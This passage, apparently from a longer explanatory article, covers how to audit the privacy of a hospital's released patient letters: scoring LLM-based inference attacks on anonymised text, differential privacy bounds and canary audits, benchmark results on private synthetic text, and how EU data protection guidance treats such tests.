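The heron keeper's letter may also mention her husband's drinking or her sister's diagnosis, and her husband and sister have privacy interests too. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores each person separately. The attacker, Claude Sonnet 4.5, first lists everyone in the edited text and then infers up to 15 kinds of fact about each, including name, age, education and phone number. An exact answer counts as one recovered fact, and a vaguer one, such as "California" for Los Angeles, counts as half.

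If person i has Oᵢ known facts and the attacker recovers Aᵢ of them, the two protection rates are

collective rate = 1 − (sum of Aᵢ) / (sum of Oᵢ),

individual rate = average of (1 − Aᵢ/Oᵢ) over all the people.

Suppose the original letter reveals eight facts about the heron keeper and two about her sister. After redaction, the attacker recovers two of the facts about the keeper and both of those about her sister. The collective rate is 1 − 4/10, or 0.6, which sounds moderately good. The individual rate gives each person equal weight, so it averages 0.75 for the keeper and 0 for her sister, who has no protection, to give 0.375.

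On the court judgments, a tool trained to find identifying phrases masked 99.7% of the direct identifiers, such as names, but the collective protection rate was only 0.33. In one example from the data, a lawyer's education can be inferred from the profession, because lawyers need a degree.

This doesn't mean the masked text gave away two-thirds of the facts, because Oh and colleagues do not subtract a no-text baseline. The attacker therefore gets credit for facts it could have guessed anyway, such as a person's sex. The researchers also count a wrong guess as full protection, so misdirection could improve a score. They acknowledge that they weight every kind of fact equally, although a leaked passport number usually matters more than a leaked nationality.

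Protecting one person can leave others exposed. The team tested the iterative anonymiser from *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab et al., 2024), telling it to protect the person who had brought each court case. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, that person's protection rate was 0.472, compared with a collective rate of 0.362 for everybody. The collective rate includes the protected person, so the rate for the others was probably even lower. With GPT-4.1, the anonymiser's collective rate was 0.359, while a simple instruction to redact identifying details about anyone reached 0.674.

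The pattern reversed on short online posts, where the anonymiser gave the best protection of the four methods tested and protected other people better than it protected the author. Changing "Married life with Lisa" to "Life with others" hides something about both spouses. Results for a hospital letter could be closer to those for a judgment than those for a post, because the letter may be long and describe several relatives.

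### Results that go out of date

Oh and colleagues compared 11 attackers on the unedited judgments. Among the people each model identified in the text, the share of facts it inferred correctly ranged from 51% for Gemma 3 4B to 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemma also missed about a third of the people. A hospital that used Gemma to test its letters would rate many of them as private even before redaction. Running the attacker on the original letters first would reveal this problem.

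The choice of attacker mattered less for the ranking of anonymisation methods. When the team replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-4.1 or Claude Haiku 4.5, the order of 38 combinations of method, model and dataset hardly changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.98. This is compatible with the unstable verdicts that Duong and colleagues found, because they compared many nearly tied editors and used some weaker attackers. The 38 combinations had collective rates from 0.13 to 0.87, so moderate changes in the attacker's skill could not reorder most of them.

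An anonymiser can also become tailored to one attacker. The iterative anonymiser's output may still contain clues that the model guiding the rewriting fails to detect but another model would find. In the experiment by Frikha and colleagues, the 7.2% accuracy appears to come from using Phi-3-small both to guide the rewriting and to test it. With three other models guiding the rewriting, accuracy was 13.5% to 15.4%. Those models also wrote the new text, so differences in their writing may explain part of the gap.

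Attackers can improve after the letters are published. Duong and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o-mini from July 2024, more than two years before their paper. If an attacker recovers 10% of the hidden facts in the hospital's letters today, a better model may recover more from the same letters next year, and the hospital cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

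## What differential privacy guarantees and how audits check it

Differential privacy limits how well any attack can determine whether the hospital used a particular letter, and epsilon sets that limit. As Ponomareva and colleagues point out, the limit holds even for attacks that nobody knows about at the time of release. Testing with current attacks cannot provide this guarantee, because a better attack may be developed later.

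### What epsilon allows an attacker

Suppose an attacker reads the release and guesses whether the hospital used the heron keeper's letter. Let S be the set of possible releases that would lead the attacker to guess "member". If the hospital used the letter, the probability of a release in S is the attack's true positive rate. If it didn't, that probability is the false positive rate. The two datasets differ by one letter, so the definition of differential privacy gives

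TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

With an epsilon of 3, e^ε is about 20, so an attacker who accepts a false positive rate of 1% can recognise at most about 20% of members, even if the attacker has the other 9,999 letters. With an epsilon of 10 and the same false positive rate, the right-hand side of the formula is about 220. No rate can exceed 1, so the formula does not limit the attack.

A single pair of ε and δ can understate the protection, though. A procedure that adds bell-curve noise satisfies many such pairs at once, and together they set a tighter limit. If δ is 0.00001, for example, an epsilon of 10 corresponds to about 2 on the μ scale of Gaussian differential privacy. The table compares the two limits on the true positive rate when the false positive rate is 1%:

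| Epsilon | Limit from the formula | Limit with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 20% | 5.4% |
| 4 | 55% | 8.1% |
| 10 | None | 37% |

A hospital that cannot set epsilon below 10 should therefore also ask its software supplier for μ or the full trade-off curve.

### How an audit puts a lower bound on epsilon

An auditor uses the same inequality in reverse. If an attack achieves certain error rates, epsilon must be large enough to allow them:

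ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

Suppose the hospital runs its whole procedure 1,000 times with a canary in the data and 1,000 times without it. The attack outputs "member" in 200 of the runs with the canary and 10 of the runs without it, so its measured true positive rate is 20% and its false positive rate is 1%. These rates would give an epsilon of at least 3.0, but the attack could have done this well partly by chance. The auditor therefore uses the bottom of the confidence interval for the true positive rate (17.6%) and the top of the interval for the false positive rate (1.8%), which lowers the bound to about 2.3.

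This result is strong evidence of a bug if the software's stated epsilon is 1. A stated epsilon of 4 is consistent with the result but not confirmed by it, since a better attack might have produced a bound of 6. An attack that only guesses gives a bound of zero for any procedure, private or not. The Finance audit described earlier found a bound of only 0.36 for a model without any differential privacy.

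The number of runs also limits how large an epsilon an audit can detect. If an attack made no mistakes in these 2,000 runs, its false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, so the audit would show only that epsilon is at least 5.6, even if the true value were 10.

Few hospitals could fine-tune 2,000 models. Auditors of large models usually plant many canaries in a single training run instead, which requires a different statistical analysis because the canaries share the same training noise.

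### Where each method adds its noise

In private fine-tuning, the noise goes into the training:

1. The software draws a random batch of letters.
2. For each letter, it computes the gradient, the change to the weights that would make that letter more probable.
3. It shrinks any gradient that exceeds a set length, so that no letter can have a large effect.
4. It averages the gradients, adds random noise in proportion to the maximum length, and updates the weights.
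5. It repeats these steps, adding up the privacy cost as it goes.

The hospital can then sample as many synthetic letters as it likes, because processing the output of a private procedure cannot weaken the guarantee. A tester can attack both the trained model and the text it generates.

Private prediction puts the letters in prompts without changing the model's weights. For each new token, the software collects the model's predictions from many prompts that contain different letters, combines them, and chooses a token with enough randomness to hide the influence of any one letter. Every token that draws on the letters uses up some of the privacy budget, so longer outputs use more of it. Because no model has been trained on the letters, an outsider can test only the generated text.

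Some versions save privacy budget by using the model's ordinary prediction whenever the private text would make little difference. Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) tested one such method in *SynBench*, a benchmark of private text generators, using about 5,000 social media posts about drug side effects. With the published settings, the method produced incoherent text. After they changed the settings to get readable text, about 90% of the tokens still drew on the private posts, and the budget ran out before the method had produced a corpus of the original size.

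Private evolution never shows the letters to the generator. In the best-known version for text, Aug-PE, it works like this:

1. A model writes a set of candidate letters from general knowledge.
2. Each real letter votes for the candidates closest to it in meaning.
3. The software adds noise to the vote totals.
4. It keeps the most popular candidates and asks the model for variations on them.
5. The real letters vote again on the new set.

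A fourth method, EPSVec, steers a model while it writes. It measures how the model's internal activity differs between real letters and letters the model made up, averages the differences into one list of numbers, and adds noise to that list once. It then adds the noisy list to the model's activity at every token. The hospital can generate any amount of text without any further privacy loss.

| Method | How the letters influence the text | What a tester can attack |
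|---|---|---|
| Private fine-tuning | Through noisy changes to the weights | The trained model or its text |
| Private prediction | Through noisy choices of tokens | The text |
| Private evolution | Through noisy vote totals | The text, or the vote totals if the tester can see them |
| Steering (EPSVec) | Through one noisy list of numbers | The text, or the list if the hospital shares it |

The epsilon for private evolution bounds the leakage to an attacker who sees every noisy vote total, and the usual epsilon for private fine-tuning bounds the leakage to one who sees every noisy update. An attacker who has only the finished text knows much less, so an audit of the text can find far less leakage than epsilon allows, even when the attack is strong.

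### An audit of the votes

In *Canaries in the Bank*, Aketi, Ullah and Gade (2026) audited private evolution through its vote totals. In their setting, the private texts stay on people's devices, and a central server sends out the candidates and receives only noisy totals. The guarantee covers a person rather than a single text, and each canary was a person with 64 texts.

The server follows the rules but chooses some of the candidates to catch its target. Out of 8,192 candidates, it replaces 64 with probes that resemble the canary's texts. If the canary takes part, the probes should receive slightly more votes. The team simulated a million rounds with the canary in the pool and a million without it, using restaurant and business reviews in one experiment and tweets in another. The theoretical epsilon was 1.70, and the strongest canary of each type gave these lower bounds:

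| Canary and probes | Reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Real person, no probes | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Real person, exact copies of their texts | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Real person, the most revealing paraphrases | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Invented person, random strings | 1.11 | 1.09 |

The best canary for an audit depends on what the attacker can see. Random strings were the best canaries here, although they were the worst in the audits of synthetic text described earlier. Nobody else's texts resemble random strings, so little besides the added noise obscures the canary's votes for the matching probes.

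The results for real people are also only partly reassuring. These attacks exposed less than 40% of the epsilon that the theory allows, but a server that chose its probes better might expose more.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy limits only the effect of the hospital's own use of a letter. If the heron keeper posted the letter on a patients' forum that was in the model's pretraining data, the synthetic letters could repeat her story even if the hospital's procedure were perfectly private.

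This kind of overlap happens even with restricted data. In SynBench, Sun and colleagues studied a dataset of posts about drug side effects that researchers need permission to use, and estimated that 9.5% of the posts were also in a public web collection. They then tested the effect of overlap with OLMo 2, whose pretraining data is public. They trained 303 private generators on sentences from cancer research and varied the share of sentences that the model had already seen. Raising that share from none to all made the synthetic text slightly more useful for training a classifier, by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points on a scale from random guessing to training on real text. Private generators can therefore perform slightly better in published tests than they would on a hospital's unseen letters.

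The guarantee also weakens for facts that appear in many letters. If 200 patients' letters mention that a certain surgeon's hands shake, removing one still leaves 199, so a differentially private corpus may well repeat the rumour. For a group of 200 letters, the guarantee holds only with an epsilon 200 times as large. A guarantee for each patient gives almost no protection to the surgeon, who has no letter of their own in the collection.

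Population-level patterns, such as the link between keeping birds and bird fancier's lung, are revealed for the same reason, and differential privacy deliberately allows this.

### When the protected unit is a word

Some tools use the term "differential privacy" for a much narrower guarantee. They replace each word in a document with a random alternative, usually close in meaning. The guarantee limits how much each released word reveals about the original word in that position. With an epsilon of 10 per word, the total for a 300-word letter can reach 3,000.

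Several words can also point to the same secret. Suppose five words in a letter, including a drug, a clinic and a blood test, would all be different if the patient did not have HIV. With an epsilon of 1 for each word, the five replacements can multiply an attacker's odds that the patient has HIV by up to e⁵, or about 148. An attacker who initially put the probability at 1% could raise it to 60%.

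Reconstruction attacks exploit these connections by giving the altered letter to a language model and asking it to restore the original words from their context. If the letter describes a patient whose "eleven tame kettles" shed feathers and droppings, the model can easily infer that the kettles were birds. The guarantee for the original word, "herons", still holds because it does not cover what the neighbouring words reveal.

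Adding more noise gives more protection but tends to destroy the text, as it did in the experiment on Anthropic's interviews described earlier.

A guarantee for the whole letter is also hard to combine with one-to-one rewriting. The rewrite of the heron keeper's letter would have to be almost as likely to result from the organ tuner's letter, so it could retain very little about the heron keeper. Sun and colleagues left one-to-one methods out of SynBench because they either break the guarantee or need this stricter form of it, which is unnecessary when a trusted hospital holds all the letters and can blend them.

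### SynBench's attack on unusual records

SynBench covers nine datasets from medicine, finance and law, and compares private fine-tuning, Aug-PE, EPSVec and a private diffusion model at epsilon values from 0.5 to 4. Its membership attack targets outliers, which are real records unlike the rest of their dataset. For each experiment, the team prepared 100 private sets, each with a 50% chance of containing a chosen outlier, and generated a synthetic corpus from each set. The attack is a version of Meeus and colleagues' word-pair attack, calibrated with four reference models.

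The attack reached an AUC of 0.82 on financial news without differential privacy. Adding differential privacy made the AUCs much lower but erratic. On the posts about drug side effects, the AUC rose from 0.39 to 0.58 as epsilon fell from 4 to 0.5, although a lower epsilon gives a stronger guarantee and should reduce the AUC. An AUC as low as 0.39 suggests that chance had a large effect on these results.

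In a few narrow ranges of the false positive rate, the attack did better than the theoretical limit. A few lucky guesses among 100 corpora could have the same effect, so this isn't good evidence that the guarantee failed. Sun and colleagues suggest that pretraining exposure might also have contributed. But pretraining is the same whether or not the outlier goes into the private set, so exposure cannot by itself push this attack above its limit.

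### A larger audit of real records

In their September 2026 audit, Sun and colleagues tried to find the strongest attack for each situation. They used four datasets (discharge summaries, posts about drug side effects, financial news and European Union legislation) and three generators (private fine-tuning, Aug-PE and EPSVec, all using the same one-billion-parameter Llama model). The five privacy settings were epsilons of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, and no privacy guarantee.

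They scored each target with 32 signals, some comparing wording and others comparing meaning. One attacker had only the synthetic corpus. Another also had similar real records, which helped show how easy the target was to match by chance. The strongest attacker could run the generator to produce reference corpora with and without the target.

Again the targets were real records, each used at most once. Some were outliers in meaning, and others had rare combinations of labels, such as patients with eight or more related illnesses. For each setting, the team generated 100 synthetic corpora, tossing a coin each time to decide whether to include a target in the private data.

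Fine-tuning without differential privacy leaked heavily. The best attacks on outliers had AUCs of 0.79 to 0.83 on three of the four datasets, and they identified 34% to 61% of members at a false positive rate of 5% or less. The attacker with only the corpus did almost as well as the others. On the fourth dataset, the discharge summaries, the best AUC was 0.64 for outliers but 0.77 for patients with rare combinations of illnesses. A hospital that tested only outliers could have missed the more exposed group.

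With differential privacy, the best AUCs fell to about 0.55–0.65. It's hard to know how much of the remaining difference from 0.5 is real, because the team picked the best of the 32 signals after seeing the results. With about 50 members and 50 non-members, the AUC of a useless signal typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.05, and the best of 32 unrelated useless signals would usually reach about 0.6. The team's signals overlap, which reduces this effect, but picking the best one could still account for much of the result. Aug-PE and EPSVec also scored around 0.6 at every setting, with or without noise.

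At an epsilon of 0.5, an attack on financial news identified 16% of members with the false positive rate capped at 5%, which is more than the guarantee allows. The limit is about 8% if the target is an extra record, or about 14% if it replaces another record, as it did in this audit. But 16% of 50 members is only eight records, so luck and the choice of signal are more likely explanations than a broken guarantee.

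Without differential privacy, the attack on fine-tuned text still had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.79 when the team chose and combined signals using separate data. The heavy leakage therefore doesn't depend on choosing signals in hindsight.

### Who carries the remaining risk

The same audit gave each record a vulnerability score, which is its average attack score as a member minus its average as a non-member. Under differential privacy, the most vulnerable tenth of records typically accounted for about 40% of the total positive vulnerability. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that the remaining risk falls on a few people, although they say the evidence that privacy training causes this concentration is only suggestive.

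Noise could produce the same pattern. If every record's true vulnerability were zero and the scores were normally distributed noise, the top tenth of records would hold about 44% of the positive total. Only 19 to 36 records in each pool had enough data for a score, so the top tenth was just two to four records.

The records with scores in the top tenth differed between releases, which could mean that each generator exposes different people or that the scores are mostly noise. The team also tested whether five properties of a record, including its length and how unusual it was, predicted its vulnerability, but none of the 210 correlations was significant after correction for the number of tests.

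A separate experiment compared outliers with randomly chosen records more directly, by mixing them in one pool and testing both against the same non-members. On European Union legislation without differential privacy, the attack identified 50% of the outliers and 12% of the random records at a 5% false positive rate. On posts about drug side effects at an epsilon of 4, it identified 7% of the outliers and 3% of the random records, a difference that could be due to chance. The AUC was still 0.127 higher for the outliers, with an uncertainty range of 0.02 to 0.24.

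These comparisons explain why audits of the same generator can give different results. Tests on random records measure the exposure of a typical patient, but a good average can hide a badly exposed minority. Tests on outliers measure the exposure of real patients who seem likely to be in that minority, provided the auditor has defined "unusual" well. Canaries are better for checking the guarantee, because it has to hold for even the strangest possible letter, and an auditor can design a letter to be as easy to detect as possible. A high score for such a canary doesn't mean a real patient is equally exposed. In the audit of private evolution, random strings gave a bound about three times as high as exact copies of a real person's texts did.

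### How useful private text is

The guarantee matters only if the text is still useful, since a hospital could achieve perfect privacy by publishing random words. In the earlier test on medical exam questions, using private synthetic text gave worse results than using no patient text, but that was with GPT-2.

The results in SynBench are more mixed. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers on synthetic text and tested them on real records. For hospital discharge summaries, one classifier scored 76 out of 100 after training on real text, 71 with synthetic text from ordinary fine-tuning, and 65 with synthetic text from the best private method at an epsilon of 4. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 53. For sentences from cancer research, the classifier scored 74 with real text and between 8 and 31 with synthetic text from the private methods at the same epsilon, depending on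 the method. No method was best on every dataset.

A classifier can do well by learning general patterns that a language model already knew. *ContinuousBench* (Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether private text can also pass on new facts. It used two collections of about 200,000 training texts each, one about invented creatures with made-up names and abilities, and the other of news articles published after the model's training data ended. The questions covered facts that appeared in about 200 creature texts or at least 200 news articles, so a private method could in principle learn them without revealing much about any single text.

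The team used Google's Gemma 3 to generate synthetic text, trained a fresh copy of the same model on it, and asked that copy the questions. Using the same model twice ensured that the second could not simply learn from a more capable one. The version with four billion parameters answered these shares correctly:

| Training text | Invented creatures | News |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 14.1% |
| Real texts | 96.4% | 70.4% |
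| Synthetic, no privacy | 92.5% | 65.5% |
| Synthetic, epsilon 100 | 13.7% | 20.6% |
| Synthetic, epsilon 10 | 3.9% | 5.8% |

Synthetic text generated without differential privacy was almost as good as the real text. Text generated with it lost most of the facts even at an epsilon of 100, which is far too high to give a meaningful guarantee. At an epsilon of 10, training the model on the synthetic news made it worse than not training on it at all.

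The private text still looked realistic. It scored 0.73 at an epsilon of 10, compared with 0.83 without differential privacy, on a measure of overall similarity to the real texts about creatures, where 1 is the best score. A hospital that judged its synthetic letters by style and range of topics could easily overlook wrong or missing medical facts.

When Liu and colleagues skipped generating text and privately fine-tuned the model on the real texts, it did only slightly better, so generation was only part of the problem. They suspect the rest comes from the limit on each text's gradient. The model assigns low probability to names and numbers, so they produce large gradients, which the limit shrinks more than the small gradients from ordinary phrases.

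Private evolution failed in this test. With the one-billion-parameter model and an epsilon of 10, its text lowered accuracy on the creatures from 1.0% to 0.2%, and on the news from 9.6% to 9.2%. The method uses the real texts only to choose among candidates the model has written, and a model trained on nothing about a creature is very unlikely to describe its abilities correctly. A hospital with letters about a new disease would have the same difficulty.

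Facts that appeared in only one text stayed hidden, as they should. After training on private synthetic text, the larger model answered 0.8% of questions about them, about the same as with no training. But it had learned only 5.0% of these facts from the real texts, so the privacy method had little to hide. For the news questions, private text began to help only when about 600 articles contained the answer. If a similar threshold applied to the hospital's 10,000 letters, a drug's side effect would have to appear in about 6% of them before researchers could expect to learn it from the private synthetic version.

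## Which test suits which release

A hospital with little time might run only a membership attack, reasoning that a release that resists it will also resist worse attacks. Meeus and colleagues give this as one reason for using membership attacks, since protection against them, they write, implies protection against attribute inference and data reconstruction. They cite *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022), which defines the main privacy attacks as games and proves how they are related. Xin and colleagues set membership attacks aside because these test models trained on the data, while their own question is what the released documents reveal to somebody with outside knowledge.

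The proofs are sound, but they have conditions that many releases do not meet.

### What resisting membership inference implies

Salem and colleagues measure an attack by its advantage. For a membership attack, advantage is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. For attribute inference, it is the attacker's success rate on members minus the success rate on non-members.

Suppose an attacker has letters with the diagnosis blanked out and uses the hospital's model to guess it. The guess is right for 70% of patients whose letters trained the model and 40% of other patients, an advantage of 30 percentage points. Anyone with the complete letters can turn this into a membership attack by hiding each diagnosis, running the same guesser and answering "member" when the guess is right. That attack flags 70% of members and 40% of non-members, so its advantage is also 30 points. If no membership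 attack on the model can have an advantage above 5 points, no attribute attack can either.

The advantage excludes the attacker's 40% success on non-members, so the proof limits only the harm that depends on the hospital having used the patient's own letter. Salem and colleagues also prove that resistance to membership inference does not protect facts about the whole population, such as the share of patients who drink heavily.

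The ordinary membership game is too weak to test for reconstruction. Its attacker knows one letter and the kind of population it came from, while the attacker in the standard reconstruction game knows every letter except one. Salem and colleagues prove that a system can resist the first attacker but be completely exposed to the second. Suppose each letter carries a random ten-digit number and the hospital publishes the last ten digits of their sum. Somebody who knows only the heron keeper's number cannot tell whether the sum includes it, but somebody who knows the other 9,999 numbers can subtract them and recover hers exactly.

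A release that resists membership inference also resists reconstruction if the membership attacker knows all the other letters. Suppose this attacker also knows that the last letter is either the heron keeper's or the organ tuner's. If a reconstruction attack gets close enough to the right one with probability γ, some membership attack has an advantage of at least 2γ − 1. A reconstruction attack that works 90% of the time gives a membership advantage of at least 0.8. If no membership attack of this kind has an advantage above 0.1, reconstruction can succeed at most 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

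Meeus and colleagues' audits are closer to this demanding version than to the ordinary game, because their attacker chooses the canary and can see the rest of the private data. But the audits tested particular attacks, and the proofs need a limit that holds for every possible attack.

Differential privacy does provide such a limit. Salem and colleagues cite a bound on the advantage of any attacker who tries to tell two neighbouring datasets apart:

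advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1).

With a negligible δ, the limit is 0.05 at ε = 0.1, 0.46 at ε = 1, and 0.9999 at ε = 10. At ε = 10, this formula rules out almost nothing, for membership or for anything that follows from it.

Salem and colleagues conclude that no single game, including membership inference, is best in all circumstances. They advise testers to design one around the threat they face.

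### When the attacker knows who is in the data

The proofs say nothing useful about redacted letters, because they start from a release that hides membership.

Knowing who is included can also help an attacker when the release itself does not reveal it. The European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) include an example of a table that counts diagnoses by sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. Suppose everyone in the table who shares a woman's sex, year of birth and shortened postcode has the same diagnosis. A neighbour who knows those three facts about her and knows that she is in the table can work out her diagnosis, but a stranger who knows only the three facts cannot be sure that the table includes her.

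This does not contradict the proof about attribute inference, because the membership attacker in that proof has the complete record, including the diagnosis. A tester who gives the attacker only sex, year of birth and postcode could find little membership risk in a table from which her neighbours can learn her diagnosis.

Xin and colleagues' test suits this situation better, since their attacker starts with a few facts about a patient and looks for the rest. They describe their result as a lower bound on leakage, so the test, like any other attack, can show that sanitisation has failed but not that it will withstand other attackers.

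### Tests for six kinds of release

Which test to use therefore depends on what the attacker will see and whether the patient's inclusion is a secret. In the table, "coin-toss comparison" means the audit that searches a release for details from both the letters the hospital used and the letters it randomly held out.

| Release | What the attacker sees | First test | Second test | What a clean result permits the hospital to say |
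|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | The whole model, and usually the public model it came from | Membership attack with reference models | Extraction from the openings of letters | These attacks could not recognise or complete the letters, even with the weights |
| Query access | Answers to the attacker's own prompts, sometimes with probabilities | Membership attack through the same interface | Extraction with many attempts per letter | The same, but only for this interface and this number of queries |
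| Synthetic text from a fine-tuned model | A fixed set of new letters | Coin-toss comparison of rare details | Membership attack using a second model trained on the text | These tests found no trace of individual letters in this corpus |
| Text rewritten by an outside model | A rewrite of each letter | Re-identification from a few known facts | Coin-toss comparison of identifiers and meaning | Attackers with this knowledge did not find the patients' rewrites |
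| Redacted documents | An edited copy of each letter | Re-identification, including by an agent with web search | Attribute inference, compared with guesses made without the text | These attackers did not identify the patients or infer the facts tested |
| Privately generated text | New letters and the stated epsilon | Canary audit of the software | Coin-toss comparison of rare details | The audit found no breach of the guarantee, which also limits untried attacks if the software is correct |

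Re-identification comes first for rewritten text because each rewrite still follows one patient's letter.

For text generated with differential privacy, the formal guarantee provides assurance against untried attacks, which a test that finds no leakage cannot provide. The strength of that assurance depends on epsilon and on whether the guarantee covers all of a patient's records. Ponomareva and colleagues still recommend an empirical audit before anyone shares private synthetic data or uses it for other work.

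### Three decisions at the hospital

Suppose the hospital first wants to publish a fine-tuned model. It tosses a coin for each letter to decide whether to train on it or hold it out, and trains on about 5,000. All the results in this example are invented. A membership attack correctly identifies 30% of the training letters at a false positive rate of 1%. In the extraction test that follows, the model does not complete any letter.

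The model should not be published. The failed extraction attempts do not cancel the membership result, and the same attack can reveal more than membership. An attacker might have a letter in which only the result of an HIV test is missing. The attacker fills in "positive" or "negative" at random, runs the membership attack on the completed letter, and accepts the guess if the attack classifies the letter as a member. The attacker would then name the right result for at least 15% of the letters used in training but only about 0.5% of the held-out ones. Salem and colleagues give the general rule that a membership attack yields an attribute attack with the same advantage divided by the number of possible answers.

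The hospital now considers keeping the model private and publishing 10,000 synthetic letters sampled from it. The coin-toss comparison finds 40 rare details in them, 22 from used letters and 18 from held-out ones. Assuming each match came from a different letter, the test reports a leak only when at least 28 come from used letters, so the corpus passes.

Passing the test is weak evidence of privacy when there are so few matches. Even if each match had been twice as likely to come from a used letter as from a held-out one, the test would have missed the leak more than half the time. The hospital therefore trains a second model on the corpus and uses it to attack the same letters. The attack has an AUC of 0.505, which is within the range of chance for 10,000 letters. To check that the attack can detect a leak, the hospital repeats the exercise in a trial run with fictitious letters inserted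 ten times each, and the attack identifies many of them.

The corpus can pass even though the model that generated it failed, because the corpus contains only part of what the model learned. The hospital can reasonably publish the corpus if it accepts the remaining uncertainty, but it should treat the model as confidential patient data. It should publish the same corpus it tested, because a newly generated one could contain something the tested one did not.

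For a third project, researchers need real letters, so the hospital redacts all 10,000. Staff write down three everyday facts about each of 200 patients, and testers use those facts to search the redacted letters. They find the right letter for 60 patients, so the redaction has failed, even if the software removed every name.

After much heavier editing, the testers find none of the 200. At 95% confidence, the true rate for similar patients and attackers could still be as high as 1.5%, or about 150 of the 10,000 people. The hospital could test more patients or give the letters only to approved researchers in a controlled system. It would still need the attribute test, which should cover relatives and colleagues mentioned in the letters as well as the patients.

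### If the model is later published or stolen

The hospital decided to publish the synthetic letters on the assumption that outsiders would never have the model. If somebody steals it, the hospital has to use the test result for open weights instead, which shows that an attacker can recognise 30% of the training letters. The thief can also choose new prompts and generate as many letters as they like.

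This thief learns nothing more about the patients from the published corpus, unless the hospital used the real letters to filter it. People who have only the corpus can learn no more than they could before the theft, unless the thief publishes something that helps them interpret it.

If a hospital offers its model through a website, a test that finds no leak there covers only what the website's users can do. A stolen copy of the model has no query limit or output filter. The hospital should therefore test the weights directly, even if it does not expect to release them, so that it knows how serious a theft would be. It can also delete the model once it has sampled the letters it needs. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend tracking the lineage of synthetic data. With those records, the hospital could tell which corpora came from a stolen model.

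### What European data protection law asks

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, does not apply to anonymous data, so a hospital in the EU will want to know whether a clean test result makes its release anonymous. For models, the European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says that regulators cannot assume every model trained on personal data is anonymous and have to judge each one separately.

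Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if, for every person whose data trained it, that data is very unlikely to be extracted directly from the model or to come out in reply to queries, whether or not the user was looking for it. In legal terms, both likelihoods must be "insignificant", taking into account all the means that the hospital or anybody else is reasonably likely to use. A model built to supply personal data from its training set, or to imitate a particular person's voice, cannot meet this standard.

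The EDPB's opinion lists membership inference, attribute inference, regurgitation of training data and reconstruction among the attacks to test. It also states that passing such tests is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. The EDPB expects the hospital to document who tested the model, when and how. Regulators may accept different levels of testing for a public model and for one that only employees can use, but the assessment must also consider unintended disclosure. If staff or someone likely to steal the failed model could extract patients' data from it, the model is not anonymous, even if the hospital keeps it in-house.

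For anonymisation in general, the opinion refers to three criteria that EU regulators set out in 2014. Data may be anonymous if nobody can single out a person in it, link records about the same person, or infer information about a person. Models do not usually contain separate records, so the EDPB expects inference to be the main difficulty for them and gives membership inference as an example.

The newer guidelines revise these criteria. The EDPB adopted them on 7 July 2026 as a consultation draft, and the consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The final version is meant to replace the 2014 opinion. The draft criteria are:

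- **No Record Isolation:** the data contains no combination of details that is unique to one person. A redacted letter that still mentions the eleven tame herons fails.
- **No Linkage:** nobody can connect the data with other information about the same person. Re-identification tests address this.
- **No Inference:** nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" inference about a person from the data. Membership, attribute and coin-toss tests all bear on this.

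Data that meets all three criteria counts as anonymous. Data that fails one is not automatically personal data, but the hospital then has to examine whether anyone could be identified as a result.

The EDPB prefers to decide whether an inference is meaningful by tracing how somebody reached it. If that is impossible, the hospital can compare a release made with the patient's record and one made without it. An inference that works equally well from both is about the population and does not count against the release. The same comparison separated the neighbour's 30% estimate of bird fancier's lung from the 90% estimate made with the heron keeper's own letter. In its draft, the EDPB therefore agrees with those who think learning from population patterns does not violate privacy, at least for deciding whether a release is anonymous.

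Membership inference can count as a violation by itself. In the EDPB's example, a supposedly anonymous dataset about a rowing club reveals that a man called Alex is in it, and therefore that he belongs to the club.

Under the draft, averages are also a poor basis for a legal decision. A dataset is anonymous as a whole only if the risk is insignificant for every person in it, and an attack can succeed by identifying just one. The possible 150 patients in the redacted letters would therefore matter, even though they are only 1.5% of the total. But the attacker needs some confidence about whom the attack has exposed. The EDPB describes an attack that correctly infers one employee's salary but doesn't show which of its guesses is right, and does not count it as a violation. This is another reason to prefer the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate to the AUC.

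Malta's data protection authority notes in *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (IDPC, 2026) that the draft takes account of EDPS v SRB, a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on 4 September 2025. In practice, this means the same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another, as the law firm Sidley explains in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

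Redacted letters could therefore be anonymous for an independent research institute that has no realistic way to identify the patients, and still be personal data for the hospital, which has the originals. If the hospital puts the letters on the internet, it has to consider everyone who might read them, including neighbours and investigative journalists. If a company rewrites letters on the hospital's instructions, they are personal data for the company because they are personal data for the hospital. The court also held that if data is personal for an organisation when the organisation collects it, the organisation must inform the people the data is about of who will receive it, even if the recipient cannot identify anybody.

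An assessment can also become outdated. The EDPB expects AI agents to make re-identification cheaper and recommends a safety margin for attackers' future abilities. If the hospital's assessment of its synthetic letters relied on the model staying secret and the model were then stolen, the hospital would need a new assessment and might have to notify the regulator and the patients.

The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed a position on simplifying the EU's data and privacy rules. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that position keeps the GDPR's existing definition of personal data. The Council still has to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament and the Commission.
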